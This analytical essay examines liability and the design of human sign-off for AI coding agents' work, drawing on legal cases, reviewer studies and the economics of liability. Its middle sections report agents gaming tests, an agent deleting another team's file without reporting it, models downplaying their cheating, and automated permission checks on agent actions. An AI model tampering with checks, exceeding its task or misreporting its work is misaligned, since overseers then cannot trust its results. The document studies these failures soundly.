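AB 316 stops makers and deployers from blaming the AI system, but a vendor would rarely need to do that if a person had approved the work. It would argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the customer's engineer should have found the flaw, and AB 316 allows both arguments. Because makers and deployers can still blame the reviewer, the law leaves the hardest questions about sign-off to the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

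### How far vendors' terms can move the risk

Vendors' standard terms tend to make the customer responsible for checking the output, as GitHub's do. Many software contracts also exclude lost profits and limit the vendor's total liability to roughly what the customer has paid over the past year. If flaw B costs the subscription company $50,000 and the agent cost $6,000 a year, the company would bear at least $44,000 of the loss under such a limit.

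The duty to review can help the vendor even if the liability limit fails, because the vendor can argue that the company ignored the vendor's instructions and was partly responsible for its own loss. As with the older cases on warnings, that argument is stronger for flaw A than for flaw B.

Companies in the middle of the supply chain can owe their customers more than their suppliers owe them. A&O Shearman describes application developers as part of this "squeezed middle". For example, a company that builds a billing agent on another firm's model might promise its customers accurate invoices, while the model's developer promises it almost nothing. If the model causes an error, the company has to pay for it and can't recover the loss from the developer.

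UK law restricts what these terms can do. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business can exclude liability for other damage caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable, and many limits in standard contracts must also be reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 separately protects consumers from unfair terms.

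An English case from 1996, *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers*, closely resembles the billing example. The council used the company's software to estimate how many people would pay a local tax. The software overstated the number by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract limited the company's liability to £100,000, but the courts held that this limit was unreasonable, partly because the company was much better able to insure against the loss and had £50 million of cover. An AI vendor that could insure against rare but expensive errors might face the same objection, though it may avoid this reasonableness test if US law governs the contract.

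California law is more permissive between businesses, but section 1668 of its Civil Code prevents companies from using contracts to escape responsibility for their own fraud or deliberate harm. A vendor that knew its agent was deleting failed tests and hid this from customers would have trouble relying on a clause requiring them to check the results. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, makers can't use a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured person.

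The vendor's terms also cannot bind the overcharged customers, who never agreed to them. The terms affect only whether the company can recover from the vendor what it repays those customers. Some go further and require the company to reimburse the vendor if an outsider sues the vendor.

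## How often do reviewers catch flaws in agents' work?

In recent studies, people reviewing the output of AI systems and similar software caught from about one in seven flaws to nearly nine in ten. Much of that range comes from what they were reviewing. A doctor correcting a speech-recognition transcript of their own dictation has an easier job than an engineer reading a refund module that an agent wrote. How researchers arrived at these numbers matters because the legal tests for hidden defects depend on what a reasonable inspection would reveal.

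### Silent defects in short programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment closest to signing off finished work, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote a single function, such as one that merges overlapping class times. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They could hand over the work only after it passed hidden checks, which the researchers told them covered only basic functionality.

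Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, the code was visibly wrong; it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining task, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

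Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), or 39.4% overall. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were much more likely to recognise the defect in the second. Some of that improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant said the first results had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions", which few engineers suspect in their ordinary work.

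Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

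Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only seven people called themselves advanced. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects fixed.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about it.

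The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. It looks as if a failure made people more careful and a single success relaxed them again. But the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

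### Where the checking broke down

Hardly anyone simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 attempts at a task with a silent defect, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks. The researchers then traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
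| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, the further checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. People who produced evidence that could expose the defect usually understood it. Most failures therefore came from not thinking of the right test, which is also why flaw B, the refund counted twice across a month-end, is hard to find.

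One of the six tasks is a small version of the billing example. The function had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Participants fixed this in 9 of 12 attempts, the best result for any task. That rate is not a good guide to how often reviewers would catch flaw B, because the planted defect affected every refund, so anyone who tested a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total wasn't zero.

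The class-timetable task is probably a better guide. The agent's code merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended, because it treated them as overlapping. As with flaw B, the code went wrong only at a boundary that few people thought to try. Participants fixed the flaw in 1 of 12 attempts.

Even so, that result wouldn't prove that such a defect is latent, because few of the participants were experts.

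The experiment has other limits as a guide to how experts review long jobs. Two-thirds of the agent's attempts were flawed, which probably kept participants more alert than they would be at work, where most of what they review is fine. They also had several minutes to review each function, which is generous compared with two hours for five days of an agent's work. On the other hand, they had little to lose, and one participant said that a high-stakes task would have received more checking.

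### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on approving single actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

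The testers blocked 143 of the agent's 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

These flaws were analogous to patent defects in the law of acceptance, since the danger was visible in the text on the screen. The experiment therefore shows how often people pay attention to a routine prompt, but provides little evidence about whether an attentive expert can find a subtle flaw. None of the participants reviewed a finished piece of work. The experiment is most relevant to a company that has an engineer approve an agent's every step for five days and then treats those hundreds of approvals as evidence of careful supervision.

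In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. These figures don't measure how often reviewers catch flaws, because most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a careful user might also reject only 3%, and a user can reject a sound plan after changing their mind. But the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a request to run a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

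Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting their own databases. The published results also leave out false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of that gap. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because the check read too much into something the user had said. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review those changes themselves.

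### Do professionals do better?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers read short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. An assertion here is a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result.

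The reviewers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but caught only 49.0% of the wrong ones, about as many as a coin toss would have. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 either way. Experience did not predict accuracy, which seems to conflict with *Looks Fine to Me*, where advanced programmers had an advantage. But the experiments tested different skills, and one included only seven advanced programmers, so it is hard to say how much expertise helps.

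Plain-English explanations didn't help either. Programmers shown an explanation that left out part of what the assertion required were more confident than those shown none, and less accurate than those shown a complete one. This is a problem for reviewers of long tasks, who often start from the agent's own summary.

The best evidence on qualified experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures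 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

This is a fairly pure case of automation bias, because the radiologists had the image in front of them and knew how to read it. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to the review, the size of the effect may be different in practice. The AI product was simulated, and a hospital would probably stop trusting a real one that was wrong on 30% of cases.

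Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from missing flaws. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT gave deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the advice was wrong in three of the six cases, and these physicians' average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got sound advice.

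In both of these studies, the doctors made their own diagnosis with advice from an AI system. Approving a drafted message is more like sign-off, because the work is ready to send. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study of physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they caught about one-third of the drafts that contained errors, close to the 39.4% detection rate for silent defects in code.

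Reviewers can do far better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests. They can probably do this because they were at the appointment and can compare the draft with what they remember, whereas the engineer has no memory of how the agent built the billing system.

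Omissions are harder to spot, even in medical notes, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. The month-end test missing from the agent's report is one such omission. People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. If that holds outside medicine, reviewers will be most inclined to trust agents on long tasks, which they are least able to check.

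The court cases about invented citations can't be used to estimate how often lawyers catch them, because the ones caught before filing never reached a judge.

### How many flaws are there to catch?

The value of an approval also depends on how often the work is flawed, and some evidence on code is encouraging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, among accepted pull requests, those written by agents were less likely than those written by people to contain a change that later led to a bug. The difference appeared throughout the projects' histories but was statistically significant only in the last quarter of those histories.

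In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, developers made more bug fixes in the week after their AI-written changes went in. They also added more features, so they may just have been busier. After allowing for this, the difference was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix was to the same files as the original change.

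Both studies include only problems that somebody noticed after the code was accepted. Flaw B would not have appeared in such data until day 100. Code can also be accepted without a person reviewing it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most of the AI-generated GitHub pull requests they examined received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

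Agents also sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the test meant to measure their work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (both 4.1%), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

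Gray Swan counts more than rigged tests as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A reviewer who checked only for enough free space would have approved the work.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative cheating rates of about 10% and 30% on a different one. After skimming the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that Fable had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

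Asking the agent is not a dependable check either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor to find the cheating and treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

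Gray Swan's figures measure how often agents cheat, so they don't cover honest mistakes like flaw B. But cheating makes flaws harder to detect, because it corrupts the evidence that reviewers rely on most. An engineer who trusts passing tests has little protection against an agent that changed the tests.

### What an approval is worth

These rates can be combined to show how much an approval should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the share of jobs that are flawed, *d* the detection rate (the share of flawed jobs that the reviewer catches) and *f* the false-rejection rate (the share of sound jobs that the reviewer wrongly turns down). The chance that an approved job is flawed is then:

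p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line counts the flawed jobs that are approved, and the bottom line counts all approved jobs. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are flawed, so *p* is 10%. A reviewer with the 39.4% detection rate from *Looks Fine to Me* catches about 39 of the flawed jobs and approves the other 61. If *f* is 5%, the reviewer also rejects 45 of the 900 sound jobs and approves 855. Of the 916 approved jobs, 61 are flawed, or 6.6%.

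The table compares this with other kinds of review. The values of *p* and *f* are illustrative assumptions, except in the last row, where both come from Kaufman and Murali.

| Review of 1,000 jobs, 100 of them flawed | Flawed jobs caught | Sound jobs turned down | Share of approved jobs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| One reviewer, d = 39.4% | 39 | 45 | 6.6% |
| Two independent reviewers, each d = 39.4% | 63 | 88 | 4.3% |
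| Two reviewers who miss the same flaws | 39 | 88 | 6.9% |
| One reviewer, d = 90% | 90 | 45 | 1.2% |
| One reviewer, d = 49.0% and f = 26.1% | 49 | 235 | 7.1% |

With a detection rate of 39.4%, approval removes only about a third of the risk. The detection rate alone isn't enough to judge a reviewer, as the last row shows. That reviewer catches more flaws than the one in the second row, but also rejects so many sound jobs that a larger share of the approved jobs are flawed.

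A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one missed. In the fourth row, the second reviewer catches none of those and rejects additional sound work, so the result is slightly worse than with one reviewer. Real pairs of reviewers will usually fall between the third and fourth rows.

In Anthropic's experiment, human testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as auto mode, the automated check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers blocked only six of those, but would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a human to the automated check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

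AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs planted in short functions, every time. When finding the bugs required knowledge of a particular business or field, and the reviewers had no specification, detection rates for four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. If a company adds a second AI reviewer without telling it how refunds should work, that reviewer may miss the same flaw as the first.

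The agent's flaw rate matters at least as much as the reviewer. If a company switched to an agent that gets 1% of its jobs wrong and reviewed nothing, 1.0% of the work it used would be flawed, slightly less than the 1.2% it would get from the first agent and a reviewer who catches 90% of flaws. But a low flaw rate makes reviewing more frustrating. Out of 1,000 jobs from the better agent, a reviewer with a 39.4% detection rate would catch about four flawed ones and wrongly reject about 50 sound ones. That reviewer might understandably begin to approve work more quickly.

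Detection rates also vary by flaw, so a single average can mislead. With *p* at 10% and *f* at 5%, if a reviewer catches 75% of flaws, as participants did with the ignored refunds, 2.8% of approved jobs are flawed. If the reviewer catches only about 8%, as in the timetable task, 9.7% of approved jobs are flawed, so a company learns almost nothing about that kind of flaw from the approval.

The formula treats each job as either sound or flawed, but a five-day job can contain several flaws. Suppose it has three silent flaws and the engineer has an independent 39.4% chance of catching each. The chance of catching all three is about 6%. An engineer who finds one, has it fixed and then signs off will usually approve work that is still flawed.

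## Who should bear the loss from a flaw that review could not reveal?

Suppose flaw B, the double-counted refund, costs $100,000 in repayments, staff time and lost customers, and no reasonable review would have revealed it. The loss could fall on the engineer who signed, the vendor that made the agent, the subscription company that used it, or a wider group that shares it through insurance, prices or taxes. Current statutes and contracts are inconsistent about which of them bears it.

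### The signer answers for everything signed

US aviation law comes close to this rule. Under a federal regulation that Elish quotes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Courts have consistently upheld this, although software controls the plane for most of a typical flight.

One advantage of the rule is that everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for a flaw. The best argument for it, though, is that people will sign without looking if a signature has no consequences. Economic theory supports this worry. In an encyclopedia entry on liability for accidents, Shavell (2008) explains that victims who are always fully compensated have no financial reason to take care.

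But this only justifies making the signing side pay for flaws it should have found. Shavell's solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both sides have a reason to take the right amount of care. For the billing system, the company bears the cost of flaw A (the missing purchase-order number, which the test report listed) but not of flaw B. Making the signer pay for flaw B wouldn't discourage careless signing any further, because a careful signer would have missed it too.

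Penalizing the engineer could also do harm. The company pays for the engineer's time, but the engineer would bear the penalty, so a sensible engineer would spend days rechecking everything or refuse to approve long tasks. In the 2004 philosophy paper *The responsibility gap*, Matthias points out that if a human expert could check everything a diagnostic machine produced, nobody would need the machine. And few engineers could pay $100,000, so the people who lost money might never recover it.

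Elish's objection is about fairness. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made things worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Without claiming that the operators were blameless, Elish objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed and run the plant.

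The comparison with pilots is also weaker than it looks. Pilots are trained to fly their aircraft and can refuse to take off, while an engineer may have two hours for a review and no power to postpone the launch.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she gives one example where the blame reached the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused technicians to give patients massive overdoses, because the display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The technicians could have known only from patients who reported pain. This is mildly encouraging for someone who misses a truly hidden flaw. Flaw B is riskier for the engineer, because once somebody has found it, a single test refund looks like an obvious check.

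### The maker answers for hidden defects

Matthias describes a traditional division of responsibility based on control. If a candle burns a house down while the owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Flaw B looks like the second case, because a billing agent isn't supposed to count refunds twice.

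Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the operator didn't control it. He argues that we can't justly hold either responsible, and calls the result a responsibility gap. In his view, society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

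But the gap is narrower for liability than for blame. A vendor can't predict that its agent will mishandle one particular refund, but it can have the agent build 1,000 small billing systems and count how many get refunds wrong. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the kind of output an existing AI system will produce is generally foreseeable, even if the particular output isn't.

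Herbosch would let outsiders who had no choice about an agent bring claims against both its developer and its deployer. He also favours strict liability for developers of highly complex systems, because deployers can't know all the risks of a complex agent. If a deployer did know them, and only it could be harmed, it could choose the agent that best suited it, and competition would reward safer products without much help from liability law.

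Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, is concerned about makers using reviewers as legal shields, for example through contracts that require customers to supervise systems they don't understand. In her words, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". She proposes moving liability to the people outside the loop, who design, test and govern the system.

Under Herbosch's proposal, deployers could not recover from the developer for harm caused by their own carelessness. That is his answer, much like Shavell's, to the objection that customers will stop checking if the vendor always pays. He also expects more care from deployers as developers tell them more about an agent's limitations, which gives vendors a reason to disclose specific weaknesses, such as trouble with month-ends.

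### The deployer answers because it chose the process

The deployer decides whether to use an agent, what to use it for and how much time the reviewer gets, and it keeps the savings. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a related argument about public agencies. It surveys 41 policies and finds that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability by shifting blame to front-line staff.

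Green would make institutions answer for the decision to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve its reasons. Companies don't face such democratic review, but the demand for evidence applies equally to them. Reviewers often miss silent defects in experiments that test their ability to find them, so a company shouldn't cite an engineer's two-hour review as a safeguard unless it has tested whether such reviews find defects.

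There is also an economic reason to make deployers pay even when they have been careful. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Suppose an agent saves a company $500 per task, but hidden flaws cost outsiders an average of $700 per task even after sensible precautions. If the company pays only when it has been careless, it will run the agent as often as it can, although each task does more harm than good on average. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will stop using the agent for these tasks.

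The company should repay the overcharged customers, though this may seem harsh when it couldn't have found the flaw. The customers couldn't have found it either, and they didn't choose the agent. Making them bear the loss would give them no useful incentive, because they couldn't have done anything differently. After repaying them, the company can claim against the vendor.

Herbosch thinks a deployer's duty should depend on the agent's complexity, how the deployer uses it and what the developer disclosed. He would not make deployers strictly liable. His approach is a reasonable way to divide the loss between the company and its vendor. For losses to outsiders, Shavell's argument seems stronger, because the company decides how many tasks to hand over to the agent.

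### Insurance spreads the loss

Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He says society doesn't hold anyone responsible for such accidents and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

The best argument for spreading losses is that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Insurance is much cheaper, so he concludes that liability must be justified mainly by encouraging people to reduce risk. A long lawsuit over a flaw that nobody could have prevented at a sensible cost does little to encourage this, so it is mostly waste.

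Herbosch gives a different reason for sharing some losses. AI agents also benefit other people, for example when a developer learns from one customer's accident and makes the next version safer. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may build too little. Herbosch therefore suggests that mandatory insurance or government subsidies could cover part of the harm.

Insurance can also weaken a vendor's incentive to prevent flaws, though Shavell explains that this depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can see how careful a vendor is can charge careful vendors less. Otherwise, it will typically sell only partial cover, so that the vendor still bears part of the loss. An insurer for AI agents would therefore want flaw rates from realistic tests, and probably records of how customers review the work.

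Insurance can spread the loss from hidden flaws whether the vendor or each customer buys it, but the vendor has more reason to improve the agent if it must pay. If hidden flaws cost $100,000 in one job out of every 1,000, a vendor that must pay for them can add about $100 to the price of each job, plus the insurer's costs, so that its customers share the loss. A vendor whose agent has fewer flaws can charge less.

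### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider". In the version Hirschoff and Calabresi set out in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), a court asks which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't have to decide how much care that party should have taken.

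In an invented example, an agent produces a hidden flaw in 10% of its tasks. The reviewer catches 40% of these flaws before they do harm, and each one missed costs $100,000. The expected loss is 10% × 60% × $100,000, or $6,000 per task. The maker can cut the flaw rate to 4% for $1,000 per task, or the company can pay $3,000 per task for a longer review that catches 60% of flaws.

| Measure | Cost per task | Expected loss per task | Total |
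|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Maker cuts flaws to 4% | $1,000 | $2,400 | $3,400 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | $4,000 | $1,600 | $5,600 |

The maker should act, because it would spend $1,000 to save $3,600, whereas the longer review would cost $3,000 and save only $2,000. Once the maker has acted, the longer review would save only $800. The case for the maker acting is even stronger if it can fix the problem once for everyone. A $1 million improvement that cuts the flaw rate to 4% would recover its cost after 278 tasks, while each longer review helps with only one task.

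The answer reverses for flaw A. Suppose it is just as common and expensive, but the agent lists it in the test report, which costs $50 to read. The reviewer should read the report because doing so removes nearly all the expected loss, and the maker's $1,000 measure would then add almost nothing.

These answers are compatible, because each side should take the precautions it can easily take. Making the maker pay for hidden flaws and the company pay for flaws it should have found gives both a reason to take those precautions.

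The maker will buy the improvement only if it expects to pay for enough of the losses. Shavell points out that incentives are too weak when injurers sometimes escape liability. Suppose the improvement costs $1,000 and prevents $3,600 in expected losses, but customers trace only a quarter of hidden flaws to the maker in time to claim. The improvement then saves the maker just $900 in expected payments, so it isn't worth buying.

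In theory, the company could pay the maker an extra $1,000 to improve the agent, whoever the law holds liable. That might work for a large customer with a custom system. But a small subscriber can't easily negotiate changes to an agent that thousands of companies use, or check whether the maker has made them.

### Poor instructions and rushed reviews

The case for making the maker pay is weaker if the company caused or worsened the problem. Suppose the company's policy is to give refunds under $5 as store credit, but nobody tells the agent, and it sends the money to customers' cards. The company could have prevented this with a one-sentence instruction, so it should bear the loss. Flaw B is different because the agent shouldn't need to be told that a refund counts only once.

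The effect of too little review time is harder to judge. Suppose the company in the invented example allows ten minutes for a review instead of two hours, and the detection rate falls from 40% to 10%. The expected loss rises from $6,000 to $9,000, so the short review accounts for a third of the new total. If a flaw then goes undetected and costs $100,000, it would be sensible for the company to bear about $33,000 and the maker the rest. Making the company bear the whole loss would be too harsh, because a proper review would probably have missed the flaw too. A court would rarely have such precise figures, but it could still ask how much difference a proper review would have made.

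If more time would not have helped the reviewer find the flaw, the rushed review shouldn't affect who bears the loss. The company might still want to change its schedule.

### A maker that cannot see how its agent is used

The billing vendor never saw the company's instructions. It may not know whether its agent is writing a newsletter or a payroll system, so it can't easily judge how much care each job needs.

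Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that placing the loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost can fail if the parties can't observe each other's costs. Neither knows which of them a court will later identify as that party, so they can't plan their precautions accordingly. A vendor and its customers might each assume that the other has tested month-ends. It is better to decide in the contract, before the work starts, who bears the loss.

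The vendor can measure how often its agent makes common mistakes without watching every job, but it can't measure how much a mistake will cost a particular customer. If it had to pay every loss in full, it would have to charge the newsletter customer for some of the payroll customer's risk. One solution is to let customers declare the value of a job and pay more for higher cover, as people do when they post a valuable parcel. A payroll company that declares a low value to save money would then bear the rest of its own loss. Employees who received the wrong pay should still be able to claim in full from the payroll company.

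### A model with no maker who can pay

The company might build its billing agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer has published the parameters. If that developer is a small research group that has little money and has promised nothing, holding the group liable for $100,000 wouldn't compensate anyone for the loss.

People who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to reduce risk and too much reason to take risks, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. The remedies he lists include safety regulation, minimum asset requirements, and vicarious liability for a party that has some control over the one that can't pay.

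When a model has no solvent maker behind it, the deployer should normally bear the loss, because it chose that model and presumably saved money by doing so. If a free model saves the deployer $2,000 per task in fees but leaves it with an expected loss of $6,000, a paid agent with a good warranty may be cheaper. The deployer may also be able to reduce the flaw rate itself, since it can test and modify the model.

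If another firm turns the open-weight model into a billing agent and sells it, that firm is also a maker and should be responsible for hidden defects in its product. If neither that firm nor the deployer can pay, the customers bear the loss, which is a good reason to require insurance before companies use agents for work that could seriously harm outsiders.

### Why a firm may owe damages when its reviewer did nothing wrong

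The company may have to pay even if the engineer made no mistake. Damages compensate people and encourage firms to reduce risk, whereas blame is a judgment about what a particular person did. According to Matthias, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The engineer didn't know about flaw B, and a reasonable review wouldn't have revealed it.

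The company can owe money even if review could not have revealed the flaw. If it promised its customers accurate invoices, it has broken that promise however good the review was. It may also be strictly liable, or it may have been careless itself, for example by choosing an unsuitable agent or setting an impossible schedule, even though the engineer did everything possible under those conditions.

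Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. So clearing the engineer of culpability doesn't excuse the company from explaining what happened or preventing it from happening again.

Sometimes both the person and the organisation are at fault. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) reports that the safety driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. But the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, repeatedly misclassified her, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also had a poor safety culture, yet criminal liability fell on the driver.

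Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the human a scapegoat for the whole system, but they make an exception for people who acted maliciously or with serious negligence. Even then, they say, the designers remain responsible for building in checks on the human. An engineer would deserve blame for hiding flaw B, or for falsely claiming to have run tests, even if those tests would have missed the flaw.

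A reviewer who did an honest job should still have to explain their review. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) worries about people who remain formally responsible for judgments they can't explain or defend, and proposes that institutions identify the decisions that somebody must be able to explain and defend. For the billing system, the engineer should be able to say what they checked, what they took on trust and why that seemed reasonable. If the answers are good, the company has no reason to discipline the engineer over flaw B, even if it has to pay the full $100,000.

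## How should sign-off be designed when reviewers miss subtle flaws?

A company can design sign-off so that reviewers catch more flaws and each signature accurately records what the reviewer did. But no approval process will let an engineer who has two hours to review five days of an agent's work find every flaw. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on long agent tasks, so most of the evidence comes from shorter tasks, other professions and companies' own accounts.

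### State what the reviewer checked

A scoped statement records which version the reviewer approved, what they checked and how, and what they accepted without checking, while an approval button records only that they approved. Auditors and engineers already sign their work under rules about what a signature means.

An auditor who signs off a company's accounts gives "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement. International auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, partly because auditors test samples instead of checking every transaction. But auditors can't narrow the work as they please. If they can't get enough evidence about something important, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

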